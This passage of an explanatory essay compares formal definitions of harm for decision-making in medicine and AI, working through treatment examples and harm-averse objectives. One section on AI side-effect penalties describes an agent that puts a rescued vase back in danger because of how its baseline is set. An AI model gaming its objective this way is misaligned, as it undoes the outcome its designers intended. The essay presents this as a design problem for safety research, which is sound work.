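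Weighting also does not capture people's dislike of singling out a victim. A policy that is certain to harm one person in a population of *n* has the same expected harm, 1, as a policy that gives everyone a 1/*n* chance of harm, yet people find the certain victim more troubling. Heidari, Barocas, Kleinberg and Levy, whose work *Quantifying Harm* discusses, proposed adding up *w*(*p*) over everyone, where *p* is each person's probability of harm and *w* exaggerates small probabilities. They found that this fits many policies that governments adopt. In this comparison, however, it ranks the spread-out risk as worse, contrary to people's judgment. If *w* turned a 1% risk into 3%, spreading the risk over 100 people would give a weighted harm of 3, against 1 for the certain victim.

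Beckers, Chockler and Halpern deal with fairness separately. A modeller lists in advance the groups that a policy should not harm disproportionately. If the average harm in any listed group exceeds the average for the whole population by more than β, the total harm rises by a penalty, α. Suppose a policy does 1 unit of harm to each of 1,000 people in a population of 100,000, so the overall average is 0.01. If all the victims belong to a listed group of 5,000, that group's average is 0.2, and with β at 0.1 the total rises from 1,000 to 1,000 + α. If the victims come from the population at random, there is no penalty. The list can include groups as small as one person, and the penalty then applies to a policy that is certain to harm a particular person but not to one that chooses its victim by lottery.

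The proposal is only a sketch. It does not specify who draws up the list or how to set α and β, which Beckers and colleagues leave to empirical and philosophical research. These choices could decide the result. A new motorway may burden a neighbourhood that no one thought to list, and if every possible route burdens some listed group, the penalty applies to every route and doesn't affect the choice between them. Because the penalty is fixed, a policy that already incurs it can harm the same group further without increasing the penalty. A fixed α also does not fully solve the headache problem, since enough headaches will still outweigh one death plus the penalty.

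### Separating harm from benefit

So far the default has been a single number, so any outcome below it can be a harm and any above it a benefit. *Quantifying Harm* allows an interval instead, from *d*ₕ to *d*_b, and treats outcomes inside it as neither. If guests at a child's birthday party normally bring presents costing $15 to $20, a $10 present harms the child a little, a $30 present benefits them, and an $18 present does neither. The formula for harm uses the lower end of the interval, and the formula for benefit uses the upper end.

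Standard cost–benefit analysis has no such interval. Including one seems closer to how people talk, since hardly anyone would say that a guest who spent $18 rather than $20 had harmed the child. Measuring benefit also accounts for the 95% chance of a cure that the rule ignored in the choice between medication and surgery. But Beckers, Chockler and Halpern do not say how much benefit should make up for a given amount of harm.

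### How hard it is to calculate harm

Deciding whether an action caused harm is DP-complete, like deciding causation. A DP problem combines two tasks, finding an example of one thing and ruling out every example of another. Here, one must find an alternative action and a set of variables to hold fixed that would have left the person better off, and show that no smaller part of the original action would have been enough. "Complete" means that no problem in the class is harder. Solving such problems probably takes time that grows exponentially with the number of variables.

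Calculating the amount of harm is complete for a class called FP^NP[log *n*]. A computer could solve problems in this class quickly if it could make a few calls to a subroutine that instantly solved hard search problems. To measure harm, it would list the possible amounts, use the subroutine to check whether the true amount is at least the middle one, discard half the list and repeat. A thousand possible amounts need only about ten checks. Measuring harm therefore takes few more checks than detecting it, but each check can be very slow without the subroutine.

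Beckers and colleagues expect most models to be small, and they suspect that symmetries will simplify the calculation for large policy decisions. Richens and colleagues disagree, pointing out that even their simple model of how patients respond to a drug has a continuous range of doses and outcomes, so a computer cannot check every possibility. But that model has just one action and one outcome, which leaves no other variables to hold fixed, and rounding doses to the nearest milligram would leave a few dozen options to compare. The objection is stronger against models with many interacting variables, which are common in machine learning.

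A recent algorithm helps with small models. Woydt, Kersting and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps*, present the first method guaranteed to find every actual cause of an event and nothing else. It assumes the event did not happen and works backwards through the equations to find which combinations of values would allow that, so it doesn't have to try each alternative value of a possible cause. The number of checks can still reach 3ⁿ, where n is the number of variables that influence the outcome, because each variable can be part of the cause, held fixed or left alone. With 14 such variables, that is nearly 4.8 million checks.

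Woydt and colleagues tested the method on 390 random models with 3 to 15 yes-or-no variables. With 15 variables, the average time ranged from 0.3 seconds for the most sparsely connected models to about 13 minutes for the most densely connected. Their attempts with 16 variables ran out of memory on a computer with 32 gigabytes, and each further variable doubles the number of combinations to store. They describe how to adapt the method to continuous variables but did not test this.

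They say their algorithm could be used to grade harm, although they do not calculate any harm themselves. The self-driving car example has only five variables, so the algorithm can easily handle cases of that size. For much larger models, using only the but-for test takes less computation, and Beckers and colleagues say this test is often sufficient. The amount of calculation then grows only with the number of alternative actions, but the test would again miss the harm in cases of preemption such as Batman's heart attack.

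## Choosing the less harmful action

Richens and colleagues designed their definition for choosing between actions before their outcomes are known. It uses a default action, such as giving no treatment, instead of a default utility. Whoever measures the harm picks the default action and compares what happens to each person with what would have happened to the same person under that default.

### Harm compared with a default action

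When we know everything about a case, the harm of an action is

max(0, *u*(default action) − *u*(action))

where *u* is the utility the person gets. Benefit is the same difference the other way round. Averaging over everything we do not know gives the expected harm, *h*, and the expected benefit, *b*. The difference in expected utility between the action and the default is exactly *b* − *h*, so an agent that maximises expected utility will accept any harm that comes with a slightly larger benefit. To make the agent more careful, Richens and colleagues have it maximise

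*U* − λ*h*

where *U* is expected utility and λ is the agent's harm aversion. With λ = 1, each unit of harm needs two units of benefit to justify it. In general it needs 1 + λ.

Harm aversion differs from ordinary risk aversion. In one of their examples, Alice has invested $80 and expects a return of $100, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, cancel it and return the $80, or make a clever trade that adds $10 to whatever she would have received. An assistant that penalises variance never makes the trade, because the trade leaves her original uncertainty in place, even though it can only help her. A harm-averse assistant never cancels the investment. It makes the trade if its harm aversion, λ, is above about 12, but with more moderate harm aversion it still gambles, multiplying her stake by 20.

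Comparing an action with the default is a but-for test, so it misses preemption. For such cases, Richens and colleagues let the user ignore some of the routes from an action to its outcome. Suppose Alice steals $1 from Bob, which prevents Eve from stealing $2. If we ignore the effect on Eve, Alice harmed Bob by $1. In a second story with the same equations, Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, who cannot stop her, shoots him so that he dies painlessly. Richens and colleagues include the effect on Eve in this case and find no harm. Under Beckers and colleagues' definition, Alice causes harm but not strict harm in both stories. Richens and colleagues' definition fits intuition better, but only because the user decides which routes to count.

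### Two treatments with the same recovery rate

Richens and colleagues introduce their approach with the example of a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both have a recovery rate of 80%, but Richens and colleagues write that doctors systematically favour Treatment 1.

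In their model, half of patients are robust and would recover untreated, 40% are resistant to Treatment 1, and 20% are allergic to Treatment 2. These traits are independent. With no treatment as the default action, Treatment 1 harms nobody, because the patients it fails to cure have the same outcome they would have had without it. Treatment 2 harms the patients who are both robust and allergic, who make up 0.5 × 0.2 = 10% of the total. Treatment 1 is therefore the better choice for any positive λ.

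*Quantifying Harm* analyses the same example with recovery as the default utility, and compares each option with all the others. Treatment 2 kills 20% of patients and harms all of them. Half would have died of the disease anyway, but they still count as harmed because the treatment preempted the disease. Treatment 1 leaves 20% of patients dead, those who are neither robust nor responsive to it (0.5 × 0.4). Of these, 80% would have recovered with Treatment 2, so Treatment 1 harms 0.2 × 0.8 = 16% of patients. The other 4% would have died under every option.

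| | Recover | Harmed (Richens and colleagues) | Harmed (Beckers and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 80% | 0% | 16% |
| Treatment 2 | 80% | 10% | 20% |
| No treatment | 50% | 0% | 46% |

The 46% is calculated from the model and does not appear in either paper. Without treatment, half of the patients die. Of these, 8% are both resistant and allergic (0.4 × 0.2). One treatment or the other would have saved the remaining 92%, who make up 46% of all patients (0.5 × 0.92).

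Both definitions favour Treatment 1. For Richens and colleagues, the difference in harm comes from the patients who would have lived without treatment, whereas for Beckers and colleagues it comes entirely from the 4% who would have died whatever the doctor did. Under a simple but-for test, both treatments would harm 16% of patients.

Even this difference depends on details of the causal model that *Quantifying Harm* leaves out. Suppose Treatment 2 clears the disease in everyone and then kills allergic patients through a separate reaction. That reaction does not occur under Treatment 1, and holding it absent makes Treatment 1 a cause of death for the 4% as well. Both treatments then harm 20%, and the definition no longer explains the doctors' preference.

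### Disagreement about the default

Beckers and colleagues object that if no treatment is the default, a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody. Minimising harm would then favour no treatment over Treatment 2, although Treatment 2 raises the recovery rate from 50% to 80%. But Richens and colleagues do not minimise harm alone. If those were the only two options, their objective would favour Treatment 2 when 0.8 − 0.1λ is more than 0.5, or λ is below 3. The objection still applies at higher values, such as the λ = 10 and λ = 100 that Richens and colleagues use in a study of drug doses. At either value, these patients would go untreated.

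Richens and colleagues object in turn to the claim that Treatment 1 harms anyone. They argue that doctors usually describe a medicine's harms by comparing it with a placebo. If another medicine would have worked better for some patients, doctors call the first one less effective for those patients, not harmful. This is a convincing account of how people use the word "harm". But a doctor with both medicines available also needs to know what the other one would have done, and a comparison with a placebo leaves that out.

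The two groups also disagree about what a default action is. Beckers and colleagues took it to be the morally preferable action, which would mean that a standard treatment could never count as harmful. Richens and colleagues call this a misconception and say the default is only a comparison, like the control group in a trial, and can change with the question. If guidelines require Treatment 1 and a doctor gives nothing, the natural comparison is with Treatment 1, and withholding it harms 30% of patients. For a passer-by with no duty to help, the natural comparison is with doing nothing, so a passer-by who gives nothing harms nobody.

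This reply works well for judging past actions but is less helpful for deciding what to do, because the agent must choose one default, and that choice can determine the answer. Suppose a hospital already uses Treatment 2 and takes it as the default. Treatment 2 then harms nobody and Treatment 1 harms 16%, so any positive λ favours Treatment 2. If the hospital already uses Treatment 1 and takes that as the default, the result is reversed. Richens and colleagues offer no general method for choosing a default either.

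### What outcomes alone cannot show

Richens and colleagues also proved a theorem in 2022 about agents that learn from outcomes alone. The theorem covers any objective that scores the circumstances, the action and the outcome, including one that penalises deaths after Treatment 2 more than other deaths. For every such objective, some change in how actions affect outcomes would lead the agent to do needless harm. Harm is needless if another action would give at least as much expected utility with less expected harm. Retraining the agent in the changed environment does not prevent this if the objective stays the same.

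The theorem assumes that the agent has at least two actions besides the default, and that none of these is better than another regardless of the outcome. If patients preferred dying after treatment to surviving without it, an agent would have nothing to learn from outcomes. The theorem also assumes that no hidden factor influences both the action and the outcome, and it uses Richens and colleagues' own definition of harm.

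The two treatments show why it holds. In a second population with the same recovery rates, Treatment 1 could harm 10% of patients and Treatment 2 nobody. An objective based on outcomes scores the treatments identically in both populations. But the agent must prefer Treatment 1 in the original population and Treatment 2 in the new one to avoid needless harm.

The theorem shows that harmful changes are possible, but not how likely they are. The proposed remedy is for an agent to maximise *U* − λ*h*, but the agent can then tell the two populations apart only if it knows the causal model, since the recovery rates are the same. When the model is unknown, Richens and colleagues suggest using the largest harm compatible with the data. That is 20% for both treatments, so this method cannot distinguish them either.

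In their dose study, also from 2022, they applied harm aversion to a published model of how symptoms respond to aripiprazole, an antipsychotic. The model was based on randomised trials. The most effective dose was 19.3 mg a day, but with harm aversion set at λ = 100, the best dose fell to 17.3 mg. Lowering the dose further could reduce expected harm by 90% while reducing the average effect by only 2%.

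In this study, harm means having worse symptoms than without the drug, and the model does not include side effects. The harm was also very small to begin with. At the most effective dose, the model's parameters imply an expected harm of about 0.005 points on the symptom scale, compared with an average improvement of about 10 points.

### Side effects of an AI agent's actions

AI safety researchers have faced a similar choice of baseline when trying to stop agents from causing damage as a by-product of their tasks. Relative reachability, which Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind proposed in 2018, penalises an agent for making states of the world harder to reach than they would be from a baseline state. An agent that breaks a vase is penalised because it cannot restore the vase later. Attainable utility preservation, which Alexander Turner and colleagues proposed in 2019, penalises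 actions that make the agent more or less able to achieve a set of additional goals than doing nothing would.

The baseline strongly affects what the agent does. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has a reason to prevent changes that other people make. If the baseline is what would have happened if the agent had never acted, the agent may undo its own good work. In a standard example, an agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. The agent then puts the vase back, because the vase would have broken without the agent. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment removes this incentive, since the rescued vase would stay safe if the agent did nothing more.

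*Quantifying Harm* does not discuss these penalties, but its definition would treat the vase differently. Suppose the owner's utility is 1 if the vase survives and 0 if it breaks. With a default of 1, putting the vase back on the belt does a harm of 1, even though the vase would have broken without the agent. Never taking it off the belt does the same harm if the agent could have saved it. With a default of 0, neither does any harm. A single default therefore cannot distinguish failing to save the vase from putting it back in danger, while a baseline of doing nothing at each step can.

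A default utility would not penalise improvements, whereas attainable utility preservation can. However, it requires the designer to know who is affected and what they value, and side-effect penalties were meant to avoid the need for that information.

### The debate in precision medicine

Researchers in precision medicine, which tries to choose treatments for individual patients, have had a similar dispute about harm. Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl argue that doctors should consider the probabilities of benefit and harm separately, as well as the average effect. Scauda, Freidling and Zhao retell Mueller and Pearl's main example in *Counterfactual Optimization of Policy Interventions* (2026). A treatment reduces the death rate by 28 percentage points in both women and men. Among women, it saves 28% and harms nobody. Among men, it saves 49% but kills 21% who would have lived without it.

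Philip Dawid and Stephen Senn defend the usual rule of treating patients whenever the average effect is positive, which means treating both groups. Aaron Sarvet and Mats Stensrud agree, and extend the rule to more kinds of treatment and outcome by maximising expected utility. *Quantifying Harm* interprets Mueller and Pearl as suggesting that doctors treat only if the probability of benefit is more than 1 + λ times the probability of harm. This is Richens and colleagues' rule with no treatment as the default, and under it doctors would treat the men only if λ is below about 1.33.

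Beckers and colleagues regard the dispute as a simpler version of their own with Richens and colleagues. Yet if recovery is the default and a but-for test is enough, their definition supports Dawid and Senn's rule. Treating the men harms 21% of them, but withholding treatment harms 49%, so treatment does less harm. The definition does not treat killing a patient as worse than failing to save one, which is one way to read "first, do no harm".

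Trials also cannot show how the same patient would have fared both with and without treatment. Scauda and colleagues note that Mueller and Pearl could calculate exact figures only because their example included a second, non-experimental dataset, and that such figures are rarely available in practice.

### A cycle of three treatments

Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument*, show that counting the people a treatment harms can lead doctors in a circle. They invent a population with latent tuberculosis and rank six outcomes from 1, the worst, to 6, the best:

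| | Worse outcome | Better outcome |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 1/6 die (1) | 5/6 still have latent tuberculosis (4) |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 develop extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis (2) | 1/2 recover, with side effects (5) |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 develop multidrug-resistant tuberculosis (3) | 1/6 recover, without side effects (6) |

Strong antibiotics benefit between 1/2 and 2/3 of patients compared with no treatment, and harm the rest. Weak antibiotics benefit between 1/2 and 2/3 compared with strong ones, and no treatment benefits between 2/3 and 5/6 compared with weak ones. A doctor who switches whenever the new option benefits at least as many people as it harms will go from no treatment to strong antibiotics, then to weak ones, and then back to no treatment.

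The cycle arises because counting people ignores the size of each harm, so escaping death counts the same as escaping nausea. Sawant and Stensrud recommend comparing average utilities, which cannot produce a cycle. If the utilities are the ranks from 1 to 6, all three options average 3.5. Other utilities that respect the same ranking can put the options in any order, so it matters which utilities are chosen.

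The example does not undermine Richens and colleagues' objective, because they measure the size of each harm. A doctor who chooses by *U* − λ*h* switches treatments only when expected utility rises, even if the current treatment becomes the new default after every switch. So a series of switches can never lead back to the treatment it started from.

It does not produce a cycle under Beckers and colleagues' definition either, because each option in a fixed set gets a single harm score. But the scores change with the set. If Treatment 2 did not exist, Treatment 1 would harm nobody, since the patients who die after taking it would also have died untreated. Once Treatment 2 exists, Treatment 1 harms 16% of patients, so the harm a drug does can increase just because another company launches a competitor.

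This is less troubling if the but-for test is enough and everyone has the same default. The harm in each context is then the best available utility minus the utility the person gets, with both capped at the default. The best available utility is the same whichever option the doctor chooses, so a new option raises the expected harm of all existing options equally. Adding Treatment 2 raises the figure for Treatment 1 from 0% to 16% and the figure for no treatment from 30% to 46%, so their ranking stays the same.

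In these cases, minimising expected harm is therefore the same as maximising the expected value of utility capped at the default. A doctor could do this using only the outcome rates from trials, without knowing how the same patient would respond to each treatment. But capped utility depends on outcomes alone, so by Richens and colleagues' theorem, maximising it would mean choosing needlessly harmful actions in some environments, according to their definition of harm.

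### Learning policies that limit harm

Recent work on learning treatment policies has mostly measured harm against a reference action. Scauda and colleagues extend Richens and colleagues' approach to the problem of changing a policy already in use. They maximise the average outcome while limiting the harm that the change could do in the worst case compatible with the data. Under certain conditions, which always hold when the outcome is either success or failure, the best method ranks groups of patients by the average gain from switching divided by the worst-case harm. It then moves each group in order directly to its best treatment until it reaches the harm limit.

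In their example, one group of patients has a 15% success rate and would have 65% on its best treatment. A second group has 55% and would have 95%. The first group would gain more on average, 50 percentage points against 40. But switching could harm up to 15% of its patients, if the new treatment would fail for everyone whose current treatment works. In the second group, switching could harm at most 5%, because the new treatment fails for only 5%. Dividing the average gain by the maximum harm gives scores of 0.50/0.15 = 3.3 for the first group and 0.40/0.05 = 8 for the second, so the second group switches first.

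In *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wu and Shi (2026) apply a similar idea to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns a series of decisions from rewards. They estimate the probability that each action leaves a person worse off than a reference action would, multiply it by a penalty, β, and subtract the result from the recorded outcome. A standard learning algorithm then learns from the adjusted outcomes. Their main measure reflects the probability of harm but not its size, so a slight setback incurs the same penalty as an equally likely disaster.

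Li and colleagues tested the method on records of 8,916 synthetic HIV patients over 60 months. A policy that ignored harm had an average outcome of 6.06 and a harm rate of 27%. With β = 5, the average outcome fell to 5.11 and the harm rate to 8%. The treatment policy in the original records did worse on both measures, at 3.35 and 38%. For these figures, they assumed that a patient's outcomes under different treatments are uncorrelated given the patient's recorded condition. No data can confirm this, so they repeated the test with correlations of 0.5 and 1. The harm rate at β = 5 was about 11% in both cases.
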